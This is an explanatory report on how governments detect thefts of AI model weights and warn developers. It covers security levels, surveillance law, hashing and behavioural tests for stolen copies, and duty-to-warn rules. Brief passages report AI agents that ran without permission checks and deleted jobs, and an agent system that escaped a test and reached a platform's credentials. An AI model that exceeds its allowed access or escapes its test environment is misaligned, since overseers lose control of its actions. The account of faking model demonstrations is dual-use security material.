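# Government warnings to AI developers about stolen or compromised model weights

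## Stolen model weights and who may notice first

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights file and enough computers can run the model, which makes the file worth stealing. A government agency will sometimes see signs of such a theft, or of a break-in at an AI company, before the company does, because the agency may be watching the thief while the company can watch only its own systems. The agency can then send a threat notification, a private message telling a named organisation that someone is targeting it or has already broken in. Police and intelligence agencies have long sent such warnings to hacking victims in other industries. The channels for warning frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, date mostly from 2025 and 2026. Warning them poses a particular difficulty because a private firm alone holds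 the weights, the logs that might show a theft, and the power to respond.

### What a thief gets

During training, software repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs improve. Nearly all the expense is in finding those numbers. The Greek news site Newsit reported in *OpenAI και Anthropic* that the strongest models cost billions of dollars, on top of vast computing facilities and specialised staff, and that a thief gets much of the resulting ability without paying for its development. The file is large but portable. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its weights as "multi-terabyte" in its February 2026 risk report, and a few terabytes fit on a portable drive.

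Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it, and would need training data and methods that are not in the file to build a successor. But the thief escapes the developer's restrictions, many of which are in separate software. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the general public and offers Claude Mythos 5, which is stronger at hacking tasks in practice, by invitation only. The two have identical weights, but Fable 5 has more of the filters that block dangerous requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is. Someone who stole the weights of the public product would therefore also have those of the restricted one.

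Copying weights also leaves the original in place. The model keeps serving customers and nothing breaks, so the owner loses one of the more common ways of discovering a theft. In an incident described in the same August report, AI agents running with their permission checks off, on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover those agents, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Someone copying weights would not need to delete anything. The incident does not prove that a copy would go unnoticed, however, because that monitoring watches AI agents, and other controls guard the weights.

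The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label training data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, for roughly two weeks. Anthropic did not know about the access for almost all of that time. ai.rud.is reported that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and that the contractors never got to the weights. Anthropic could end the access quickly because it still ran through systems that the company or its vendors could shut down. A thief with the weights, by contrast, can run the model on other machines and make further copies without needing anything more from the developer.

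### Four kinds of compromise

An agency may not know exactly what has happened when it warns a developer. The word "theft" is also too broad, and at least four situations are worth distinguishing.

In the simplest case, an outsider copies the weights. The intruder has to reach the machines that store them, get past the approvals that guard them, and move a very large file out. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems so that the last step takes longer and is easier to detect. Two terabytes take about 44 hours to move at 100 megabits per second, and more than 18 days at a tenth of that speed. A developer warned during the transfer could still stop it before all the weights are lost.

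A developer may also discover an intrusion without knowing whether the attacker took model weights. Two companies that are not frontier developers suffered such breaches in 2026. Hugging Face, a platform on which others publish models, announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no tampering with public models but was still determining whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data. OpenAI later concluded that the agents were probably its own and had escaped from a test. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, discovered a breach on 6 October and suffered another later that month. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the intruders obtained account secrets, billing records,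 datasets and "other AI-related data", a phrase that could include model weights. Fireworks published its updated findings on 9 November, nearly five weeks after it discovered the first breach. In such cases, an agency's evidence of what was taken could be more useful to a developer than news of the intrusion.

An insider, such as an employee or contractor, may not need to break in to pass weights to an outsider, and a legitimate login looks like ordinary work. Anthropic counts as "sophisticated" any insider who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them. It requires a second employee to approve requests for the weights, which makes it harder for one person to take them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has partly relied on sharing information with fewer staff. According to Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times story from July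 2025, staff on one secret project had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. If such measures fail, the first clear evidence may appear with the recipient, where an intelligence agency might see it but the developer can't.

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. A competitor sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's working definition of a successful attack requires roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and a real improvement in the copying model on tests of coding, hacking or biology. The developer is usually well placed to notice first, since the questions pass through its own service. It can close the accounts, and a government agency can tell it who is behind them. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as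 developers make distillation and other routes more expensive.

### How well developers protect their weights

RAND (2024), an American research institute, defined the five security levels usually used to judge how well model weights are protected, and matched each to a kind of attacker. SL1 is off-the-shelf protection and stops amateurs. SL2 should stop professionals looking for an easy target, SL3 crime syndicates and many insiders, and SL4 most routine operations by leading state hackers. SL5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and involves advanced network isolation and some measures that were not yet feasible when RAND wrote. RAND estimated that an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the best-resourced state would have more than an 80 per cent chance.

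*Anthropic and OpenAI systems vulnerable to Chinese state hackers* (Financial Times, 2026) reported on 4 December that reviews had found both companies lacked enough protection against sophisticated attempts to steal weights and other research. Two unnamed people told the newspaper that the companies were at or just below SL3. Reuters said it could not verify this in *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, published by Daily Sabah. Free Press Journal (2026) quoted Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that neither is fully at SL3 and that SL3 is "well below what you need" against a state like China.

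The ratings are based on little public evidence, but Anthropic's own statements are consistent with them. In February it wrote that it had built its protections against most non-state attackers (criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies). It excluded states that can chain together "zero-day" flaws (flaws unknown to the software's maker) and sophisticated insiders. According to ai.rud.is, the August report kept those exclusions and added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard. Anthropic listed ten controls in that report but blacked out its caveats on six of them, so outsiders cannot tell how well they work.

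None of this is likely to change quickly. Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling supply chains more tightly and restricting employee access, which could slow model development. According to Babel, OpenAI had taken some of these steps by mid-2025, keeping much of its technology on machines without an internet connection and blocking outgoing connections unless someone had approved them. But a model that serves customers has to run on machines that can receive their requests. Anthropic also expects the number of places to attack to keep growing as it adds computing capacity from providers with uneven security.

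The potential loss has also grown. In the first week of December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that unpublished discoveries at AI companies threatened widely used encryption. The agency and other officials added that the danger was not immediate. An adversary that obtained the discoveries, by theft or through its own research, could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. A thief inside a developer's network might therefore want research notes as much as weights.

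RAND's levels measure how hard weights are to steal, and a company could in principle detect a theft that it failed to prevent. Still, an attacker good enough to defeat the controls has a fair chance of defeating the alarms. The attackers whom developers admit they cannot stop are also the ones whom intelligence agencies spend most of their effort watching. This seems to me​

an that a government will sometimes be the first to know, though nobody outside government can say how often.

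### The public record of thefts

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, recorded no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed theft from a frontier developer appears to have become public between then and early December 2026. Accounts of the Financial Times story describe weak protection but don't mention any theft.

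The absence of thefts from the public record is some evidence against theft by criminals, but rather weak evidence against theft by states. A theft becomes public only if someone detects it and then chooses to disclose it. A criminal group that sold access to a stolen model would run a real risk of exposure, since customers and researchers might recognise the model. A state that used it quietly inside its own agencies would run much less risk, and another government that found out might keep the theft secret to protect its source.

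The International AI Safety Report also noted that developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold. According to Free Press Journal, Rosen concluded that AI companies would benefit from access to classified threat assessments and government security expertise. These assessments describe what foreign services can do and want, which is broader than a warning to one company that something is happening to it.

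### Warnings, advisories, sharing and reports

A threat notification is a private message to one victim that calls for immediate action. For example, an FBI agent might phone an AI developer's head of security to say that one of the company's servers is sending data to an address that a foreign intelligence service controls. Governments and AI companies also exchange several other kinds of messages that people easily confuse with threat notifications.

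In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defence agency, published an advisory on distillation by six AI firms based in China, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A public advisory goes to everyone, so a developer can learn from it what to look for, but not necessarily whether an attacker is in its own systems.

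Information sharing is a continuing exchange that doesn't depend on a particular incident. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), for example, described how hackers had misused Claude, partly so that other developers could recognise the same patterns. A company sends an incident report to a government after something has happened, often because the law requires it. An example would be a developer's report to California's Office of Emergency Services under the state's 2025 law on frontier AI.

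*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, distinguishes sharing from reporting. It treats reporting as typically running from industry to an authority, and has no category for an urgent message from an authority to one company. The omission matters because sharing depends on trust built over time and reporting on a legal trigger, while such a message depends on an agency's willingness to disclose something it knows.

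### The steps of a warning

A warning starts with evidence, such as an intercepted message about a stolen file or a developer's data on a server that police have seized. Someone at the agency has to recognise what the material is and whose it is. Officials then decide whether to tell the company, which may mean weighing the company's need against the risk of exposing an investigation or a source. If they decide to tell it, they must release the information in a form that the recipient may lawfully see, which can remove the most useful details. The warning then has to reach someone at the company who will believe it and has the authority to act. The warning delay is the time from the first evidence to that point, and it can last until it is too late to interrupt a transfer.

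The company then searches its logs, closes off access and tries to establish what was taken. Finally, it replies to the agency, which may have evidence of only part of the intrusion and need the company's records to learn whether the weights were stolen and who else the same attacker has reached.

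## How a government learns of a theft

An agency usually finds evidence of a theft outside the developer's network, for example in a hacker's messages or on a rented server abroad. The agency may be able to identify the thief but not what they took, or it may find a file without learning where it came from.

### Sources of evidence

One way a government can learn of a theft is by spying on the thief. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagine a foreign state stealing a powerful model's weights, probably with an insider's help. They suggest that US intelligence might intercept communications showing that foreign actors know about the model and plan to take it. They add that a theft is easier to detect after it has happened, but that detecting it then is less useful. An intercept could contain the developer's name, a hacker's instructions or a claim of success.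 The claim would be harder to verify, because hackers have reasons to exaggerate to their superiors and "we have the model" could mean the weights, an API key or a large set of answers copied from the model.

A theft might also show up in what the thief builds. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino propose that US intelligence agencies track rivals' computing facilities, research and model capabilities. They estimate that China's AI industry is roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If a Chinese developer suddenly closed that gap, that would be a reason to look for a theft, but fairly weak evidence of one, because distillation or good research could also explain it.

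Hackers often route their traffic through rented or hijacked servers, which police can seize and intelligence agencies can sometimes watch. Such a server may contain victims' network addresses, stolen passwords and a list of files with their names and sizes. Several terabytes of files named after an unreleased model would suggest a theft, but the names don't prove what the files contain, and the thief may have encrypted them or already moved copies elsewhere. An agency that secretly watches the server could see a transfer in progress, which might give the developer hours or days to stop it. Seizing the server may stop the transfer sooner, but it also alerts the thief.

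Police investigating one break-in often find signs of others, because hackers reuse servers and tools. The police might recover a list of targets that includes an AI developer, or login details that a supplier held for the developer. For example, an investigation of the data collection platform that contractors exploited in April 2026 could have led investigators to Anthropic. But a developer's name on a target list doesn't show that the hackers got in, and the other victim's logs won't cover what happened inside the developer's network.

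An allied intelligence service may pass on a short report that names the developer and the suspected thief but leaves out how the service knows. The receiving agency then has trouble judging how reliable the report is. It may also need the ally's permission before telling the company. Two allies reporting the same theft may be relying on the same source, in which case the second report adds little.

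Security companies see intrusions across many customers' networks. They can often give a government samples of the malicious software, network addresses and dates, and can link an attack to a group they have followed before. They know much less about networks they don't monitor, and they may be unable to tell which government or criminal employs the group. If the developer is a customer, the security company would normally tell the developer directly, and the government might hear later or not at all.

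An informant can explain things that technical evidence leaves out, such as who asked for the weights and who was paid. Wasil and colleagues recommend a government hotline with staff trained to recognise AI emergencies, partly because worried employees may not know whom to contact. An employee might report a colleague who requested unusual access without knowing whether any data left the company. Informants can also be mistaken or hold a grudge.

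Finally, someone may offer the weights for sale. The seller might name a price and provide a screenshot, a fragment of a file or a demonstration through a chat window, but such evidence is easy to fake. A seller who does have the weights may also refuse to share enough of the file for anyone to check, since the buyer could then leave without paying.

### How the FBI searches for victims

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is the best-documented means by which the US government spies on hackers and then warns their victims. It lets intelligence agencies require American communications and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad. A special court approves the agencies' procedures for up to a year at a time, and the agencies then choose targets without a court order for each one. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in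 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community.

Suppose a foreign hacker manages rented servers from an email account with an American provider, and an agency targets the account and collects its messages. An FBI analyst can then search the collected data for possible victims' identifiers, such as an AI developer's internet addresses. Because the developer is an American company, the law treats this as a search for a "US person".

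In a July 2023 letter to congressional leaders, the FBI (2023) said that such searches show whether hackers are still researching a victim or have already broken in. It described Chinese hackers who had entered the networks of a major US transport hub. The searches identified which part of the network they had reached, so the FBI could direct the operators to it and help fix the flaws. An AI developer could use that kind of detail to tell whether hackers had broken into its sales department or got near the weights.

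The FBI also wrote that 97 per cent of its raw technical reporting on malicious hackers in the first half of 2023 came from Section 702. The figure for its reporting on emerging technologies, including AI, was 92 per cent. The letter was partly an attempt to persuade Congress to renew the law, and the percentages don't show how many victims the FBI warned or how many it would have missed without the law.

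Section 702 is also less useful against a careful thief. American providers can hand over only what they hold, and can't decrypt messages when only the users have the keys. A foreign intelligence service that kept stolen weights on its own machines and discussed them on its own networks would leave those providers with very little to hand over. US agencies would then have to rely on other kinds of collection abroad.

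### The dispute over warrants

The FBI doesn't need a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about Americans. Critics object because the data includes Americans' communications with foreign targets, which the agencies collected without any court finding against the Americans. For instance, a search for an AI developer's email domain could return an employee's correspondence with a foreign researcher who is a target.

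In September 2023 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, published its review of the programme. The Washington Times (2023) reported that all five members agreed the programme was valuable, but two refused to sign the report. The report's most important recommendation was that agencies should show a court "probable cause" before checking an American's name against the data.

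In a separate statement quoted by the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, Board chair Sharon Bradford Franklin wrote that the government could show the value of the programme overall but had struggled to show the value of searches for Americans. She thought that "defensive" searches, meant to protect the person or company searched for, carried the same privacy risks in most cases. But she counted victim searches among the FBI's strongest examples, and thought the government would likely be able to show probable cause in those cases or use an exception for consent or emergencies.

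This is a reasonable answer for a case like the transport hub, where the FBI already had evidence of an intrusion. It works less well at the start of an investigation. If the FBI has only a developer's name on a hacker's list, it may struggle to show probable cause, and it would need the search to find out whether anything had happened. An emergency exception might not apply either, because the FBI doesn't yet know that there is an emergency.

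Consent looks more promising for AI developers, since there are only a few frontier companies and the FBI could ask them all in advance. With standing consent, the FBI also wouldn't have to call a company when it became suspicious and thereby reveal that it had seen something. A company could agree to searches for its own domains and network addresses, but presumably not for its employees' personal accounts, which hackers who want an employee's password may well target first.

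The digital rights group EFF (2026) has long argued that the FBI should need a warrant before looking at Americans' communications. Supporters of a warrant point to past misuse. A coalition of more than two dozen groups wrote in November 2026 that agencies had used the data to spy on protesters, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*. But the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026) published a criticism of that year's reform bills that described one, the SAFE Act, as essentially the bill Congress had rejected in 2024.

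The FBI now runs far fewer of these searches. It made 119,383 in 2022 and 57,094 in 2023, according to The Record, and the anoni.net article gives 5,518 for 2024 and 7,413 for 2025. The totals cover every kind of search for Americans, so readers can't tell from them whether the FBI is finding fewer hacking victims. They may also be incomplete. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes press reports of an unpublished court ruling that criticised agencies for searching with filter tools and not logging the searches.

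### The law's status in December 2026

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues. The surveillance court had approved new procedures in March, and the law keeps existing approvals in force until they expire. The Brennan Center gives the expiry date as 17 March 2027.

Congress has not agreed on a replacement. The House voted 235 to 191 in April to extend Section 702 to April 2029, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 in June against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Some members want to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, but as of 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to do so.

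Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, though he worried that companies might start refusing to cooperate. They would have a weak legal case for refusing before March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the government can still ask the court to enforce existing orders, and that the companies keep their protection from lawsuits.

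After the approvals expire, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target whose communications it wanted from American providers. It would have to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. It may be able to show this for a known military hacking unit, but doing so would be harder for an unidentified hacker, and a criminal selling weights for money might not qualify as either. A full lapse would leave the FBI with less data to search, while a warrant requirement would restrict its searches of data it already had.

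### Proving that a file is the real model

When an agency finds a large file, or a seller who claims to have one, it still has to work out whether the file contains the developer's weights. The agency normally has no copy of the weights to compare with the file, because the developer keeps them secret, even from the government.

The simplest check compares hashes, short codes that software computes from a file's contents. Identical files always produce the same hash, and with a good method the chance that two different files share one is negligible. A match would therefore be close to proof that the file is the developer's. But the agency needs the developer's hash, and changing a single number in the file changes the hash. A thief who compresses the weights, trains the model a little further or splits the file differently would defeat the check, even unintentionally.

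An agency can instead test how the suspected copy behaves by asking it and the developer's public model the same questions and measuring how closely the answers agree. The test includes odd questions on which unrelated models tend to differ. The agency doesn't need the developer's help if the model is sold to the public, but the test works poorly for a model used only internally, because the agency may have nothing to compare the copy with. Rosen and Covino note that government testing of internal models is voluntary and uneven. Comparison with a public model can also mislead, because the developer's service may block requests that the model would otherwise answer.

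Distillation causes a more basic problem, because a distilled model may answer much as the original does, including making the same mistakes. An investigator relying on a behavioural test could therefore mistake a distilled copy for a stolen one. The difference matters because the developer would respond to distillation by closing customer accounts, but to theft by searching its most sensitive systems.

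If the demonstration is a chat window, a fraudulent seller can fake it more convincingly than with a distilled model by secretly forwarding each question to the developer's own service and returning the answer. The demonstration would pass because the answers come from the real model, running on the developer's machines. The agency could check for this by sending an unusual phrase and asking the developer whether it appeared in the company's logs, but it would then have to involve the developer before knowing whether the offer is genuine.

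Comparing the weights themselves is a better way to tell theft from distillation. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with different weights even if they give similar answers. Light retraining usually leaves a stolen copy's weights close to the original's. The comparison can therefore still work after changes that break a hash match, but either the agency must give the developer the suspicious file, or the developer must give the agency its weights or a numerical summary of them. The agency can't run the comparison if it can only query the suspicious model remotely.

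Developers can also plant a fingerprint during training by teaching the model to give a strange reply to a secret phrase. A distiller who never sent the phrase would probably not copy the reply, so the fingerprint could help distinguish a stolen model from a distilled one. Further training might erase the fingerprint, and the forwarding trick would still work. The agency would also need to know the phrase, which the developer would want to share with very few people.

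### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that 1 per cent of offers to sell a frontier model's weights are genuine, and that an agency's behavioural test returns a match for 95 per cent of true copies and 5 per cent of everything else.

Out of 10,000 offers, 100 would be genuine, and 95 of those would pass the test. The other 9,900 would be false, but 495 of them would pass too. That makes 590 passes, of which 95 are genuine, so an offer that passes has about a 16 per cent chance of being real:

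P(genuine | match) = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

An offer that passes a test with 95 per cent accuracy is therefore still probably false. Passing is useful evidence, though, because it raises the chance that the offer is genuine about sixteenfold. Failing is also informative, because only 5 of the 9,410 offers that fail would be genuine.

Other evidence can change the answer a lot. If the agency had already seen hackers inside the developer's network, it might put the initial chance of a genuine sale at 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and a match would then raise it to about 68 per cent. More convincing fakes would make a match weaker evidence. Suppose one in five false offers used a distilled model or forwarded questions to the real one, and these passed the test as often as true copies. Starting from 1 per cent, a match would then raise the chance of a genuine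 sale to only about 4 per cent. Repeating the test wouldn't help much, because the same fakes would keep passing.

Suppose the agency also has a list of the developer's hashes, and that 60 of the 100 genuine sellers provide an unaltered file. Those 60 would match and practically none of the false offers would, so a match would make the agency almost certain that an offer was genuine. The lack of a match would be fairly weak evidence against a theft, lowering the chance from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, because 40 genuine offers would remain among 9,940. If an unmatched offer then passed the original behavioural test, the chance would rise to about 7 per cent.

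### What a hash list would require

A hash doesn't contain the weights and can't be used to reconstruct them, so a developer could share it at much less risk than the model. The list would need more than one entry per model, because developers save many versions during training and often store each as a set of smaller files. Hashes of each file, or of smaller blocks within it, would let the agency recognise a fragment. The developer would have to add entries whenever it saved an important new version, including versions of unannounced models.

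The list of hashes would be sensitive even though individual hashes are not, because its length and dates could reveal how many models a company was training and when. A fraudulent seller who obtained the list could also quote real hashes as false proof of having the weights, so the agency would have to compute each hash from the seller's data and ignore any the seller supplied. The company and the agency would need a secure way to update the list and an agreement on who could search it.

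With a hash list, the agency could check a file within minutes instead of asking the developer each time, and could do so before deciding whether to tell anyone what it had found. Rosen and Covino recommend that the NSA offer frontier developers voluntary threat detection, but their memo doesn't mention hash lists. Such a partnership would be a natural place to keep one if developers were willing to list their unreleased models, which an agency would otherwise find hardest to recognise.

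## Deciding to warn and clearing intelligence for release

US rules push officials to tell a developer about a theft, but none of the main ones gives a company a legally enforceable right to a warning. Even when officials want to warn a developer, clearing the intelligence for release can take a week, which may be long enough for a thief to finish copying the weights.

### What the rules require

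The US rule that best fits a hacked AI developer is Executive Order 13636, published in the Federal Register as *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013). It ordered the Attorney General, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to issue instructions for producing unclassified reports of cyber threats "that identify a specific targeted entity". Officials also had to set up a process for getting these reports to the target quickly and a system for tracking what became of them. On paper, then, if the NSA found that hackers were targeting an AI developer, officials should write an unclassified report and deliver it to the developer. But the instructions also had to protect sources, methods, operations and investigations, and the order sets no deadline for delivery.

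Under the order, classified reports go only to critical infrastructure companies authorised to receive them. The order defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on the country. A theft of weights doesn't incapacitate anything, since the developer's own copy keeps working. The order also speeds up security clearances for infrastructure staff, giving priority to a list of the systems at greatest risk. That list excludes commercial IT products and consumer IT services, so a company best known for a chatbot might struggle to claim priority.

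The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shares its initials with the agency CISA but is separate from it, applies to companies in any sector. Section 103 requires four senior officials to issue procedures that "facilitate and promote" information sharing by the federal government. The procedures must cover sharing classified indicators of compromise with people who have clearances, sharing indicators that the government can declassify, and sharing information about threats to a particular company that would help it prevent or limit harm. They must also include a way to tell recipients promptly when an indicator turns out to be wrong.

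Congress thus required procedures for warning companies, but not any particular warning. An agency that followed the procedures and decided not to tell a developer would have complied. Under a neighbouring provision of the U.S. Code, sharing information with one company doesn't give that company or any other a right to similar information. If hackers targeted three AI developers and the government warned one, the other two would have no claim under the act.

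As of early December 2026 the act is in force, but it will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. It was due to expire on 30 September 2025, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two lapses since then. Congress has kept reviving it for short periods. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House's version of the annual defence bill would extend it through 2035. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long extension. He wants an amendment to stop officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

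Another lapse of the act would probably affect a developer's reply more than the warning itself. The FBI called hacking victims before 2015 and wouldn't need the act to do so again. But the act protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share indicators with the government or each other, and a developer's lawyers might hesitate to send technical details without that protection. The effect so far seems small. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing, though the uncertainty may have put off new participants.

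Once police are investigating a crime, they have a firmer obligation to warn victims than intelligence agencies do. A federal law on victims' rights requires investigators to identify victims as soon as they can without interfering with the investigation, and to keep them informed, subject to a similar condition. A company can count as a victim if it has lost money. The Attorney General's guidelines on victim assistance turn the law into instructions for FBI agents and prosecutors. But the law doesn't give victims a right to sue if investigators fail to inform them. A separate law lets victims enforce a right to notice of public court hearings, but in a hacking case those hearings come long after the theft, and only if the police arrest someone.

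US intelligence agencies have an explicit duty to warn, but only about violence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set out this duty in Intelligence Community Directive 191, *Duty to Warn*. The directive requires an agency with credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping to warn the intended victim or whoever protects them. The target can be a place of business, so an agency would have to warn an AI company about a plan to bomb its offices, but not about a plan to steal its models. Victims can't enforce even the duty to warn about violence in court. The directive dates from July 2015, and a July 2026 copy of the Federation of American Scientists' list of intelligence directives shows no amendment.

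But the same theft might trigger an urgent report inside the government. ODNI's *ICD 190*, which covers critical information for the country's most senior officials, includes malicious cyber activity with "significant consequences". If a rival state stole a frontier model, the White House could therefore hear about it well before the developer did.

The European Union's NIS2 Directive of 2022 makes national computer security incident response teams responsible for sending early warnings to the companies it covers, in near real time if possible. The teams can prioritize the most serious risks, and governments need not supply information if doing so would harm their essential national security interests. A spy agency's evidence would therefore reach a developer by this route only if the agency chose to pass it on. The directive provides no remedy for a company that a team fails to warn. Its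 list of sectors does not include AI development as such, although a developer could be covered through another business, such as cloud computing.

### Reasons to delay or stay silent

The usual reason for withholding a warning is that it can expose a source. *Unveiling Public Safety* (Pfaff and Ripley, 2024), a paper for the US intelligence agencies' own university, quotes former intelligence officials who said that adversaries can sometimes work backwards from released information to its source. The adversary can then feed the source false information, or arrest or harm the person. Suppose only six members of a hacking unit know which account they are using to copy a developer's weights. If the developer closes that account the day after one of them mentions it in a message, the unit may well suspect that someone is reading its messages. If the developer were known for good monitoring,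 the unit could more easily assume that the developer had detected the copying itself. Agencies may therefore find it riskiest to warn companies with poor monitoring, which need warnings most.

An agency may also want to let the thieves continue for a while so it can watch their server. It could learn who they work for and which other companies they have entered, and it might find a way to delete the stolen files before anyone runs the model. This can justify briefly delaying the warning, especially if the copying has only just begun. But the plan fails if the agency misses even one copy.

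In a criminal case, investigators may fear that the company will alert the suspect. A developer that learns it has a disloyal employee may confront or dismiss them before the police have enough evidence to charge anyone. The person who receives the warning could also be the thief or a friend of the thief. Warning one executive who has no connection with the suspect is often better than not warning the company at all.

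Officials may also hold back because the evidence is weak, but they can easily set the standard too high. As an invented example, suppose that responding to a warning costs a developer $5 million in lost work, whether or not the warning is correct, and that stopping a real theft would save $500 million. The warning is then worth sending if the chance of a theft is above 1 per cent:

5 / 500 = 0.01

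Suppose the warning also carries a one-in-five chance of losing a source worth $100 million to the government. That adds an expected cost of $20 million and raises the threshold to 5 per cent, still far below the proof a court would require. But if the copying has already finished, a warning might save only $50 million, by keeping the thieves away from the next model. The threshold would then be 50 per cent. An agency that waits for better evidence may therefore miss the chance to stop the theft, which would make staying silent look sensible.

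Nobody can reliably estimate the value of an intelligence source or the harm from a stolen model. An agency that loses a source feels the loss directly, while the developer and the public bear most of the harm from a theft. The agency may also never learn what harm a warning would have prevented. These incentives probably lead agencies to warn too rarely, even if every official acts in good faith.

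### The case for a duty to warn

Pfaff and Ripley report that a RAND commentary called for extending the intelligence agencies' duty to warn to cover non-violent threats to the private sector, such as cyber attacks and intellectual property theft. Its reasoning was that most possible targets of foreign threats are now outside government.

The best argument for extending the duty to warn to stolen weights is its procedure. Under ODNI's directive on violent threats, one senior officer confirms that the information is credible and specific, and a different one decides whether to waive the warning. If it is unclear whether the information meets the standard, the agency should warn unless a ground for waiver applies. The agency must record its decisions, including its reasons for any waiver. None of these steps depends on the threat being violent. If they applied to stolen weights, a particular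 official would have to decide not to warn a developer and write down why, so a developer couldn't go unwarned just because nobody acted. The wording would need some changes, because the current duty covers "impending" threats and a developer also needs to know about a theft that has already happened.

But the grounds for waiver might exempt officials from much of the duty. Officials can waive a warning about violence if it would "unduly endanger" sources, methods or operations, including those of a foreign government that supplied the information. Agencies would often learn about a state's theft of weights from such a source. A new duty might therefore apply mainly to cases involving criminals or seized servers, where the FBI would probably have warned the company anyway. The record of a waiver would still help, because an inspector could later check whether the danger to the source had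 been real.

A duty to warn companies about every theft of commercial secrets could also overload agencies with reviews and companies with vague warnings, because hackers steal such secrets far more often than foreign agents plot murders. This is a good objection to the broad version in the RAND commentary, but a duty that covered only frontier model weights would involve just a handful of companies. The narrow version is harder to defend as fair, since a jet engine maker could reasonably ask why an AI company deserves a warning when it doesn't. One answer is that the duty also protects the public, because whoever steals a model can use its most dangerous abilities without the developer's restrictions. The same reasoning would cover a few other secrets, such as methods for making a dangerous pathogen, but not most trade secrets.

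A duty to warn that companies could enforce in court looks like a mistake. To prove that an agency had known about a theft, a developer would need the intelligence the agency was protecting, and the government would fight to keep it secret. Officials who feared lawsuits might also send warnings on almost no evidence. Pfaff and Ripley point out that releasing intelligence that proves wrong can badly damage the agencies' credibility. A developer that had shut down its systems after two false warnings might ignore a third.

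A narrow duty inside government, with a deadline for each decision and a written reason for any refusal, would avoid most of these problems. It probably wouldn't lead to many more warnings based on the most sensitive sources, but it could help in ordinary cases, where the main danger is that a report sits in a queue.

### Clearing a report for release

Another invented case shows how a decision to warn becomes a message that a company can read. The NSA has been reading the messages of a foreign military hacking unit. One morning an operator tells his commander that the unit is copying an unreleased model from a developer in California. The operator is using a contractor's account and sending the data to a rented server in the Netherlands. He copies for five hours each night, at 100 megabits per second, to hide the traffic among the company's backups. The weights take up two terabytes, so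 he needs nine nights, and he has finished three.

The NSA collected the intelligence, so as its originator it controls what others may release. The FBI, which would normally contact the company, needs wording that the NSA has approved. It asks for a tear line, the part of an intelligence report written for release at a lower classification. The rules are in ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*. The request must state who will receive the text and what they will use it for. The FBI can also propose its own wording, which is useful because its agents may know better than the NSA's analysts what a company can search for. If the NSA refuses, it must give a reason, and the FBI can appeal to the head of the NSA and ultimately to the Director of National Intelligence.

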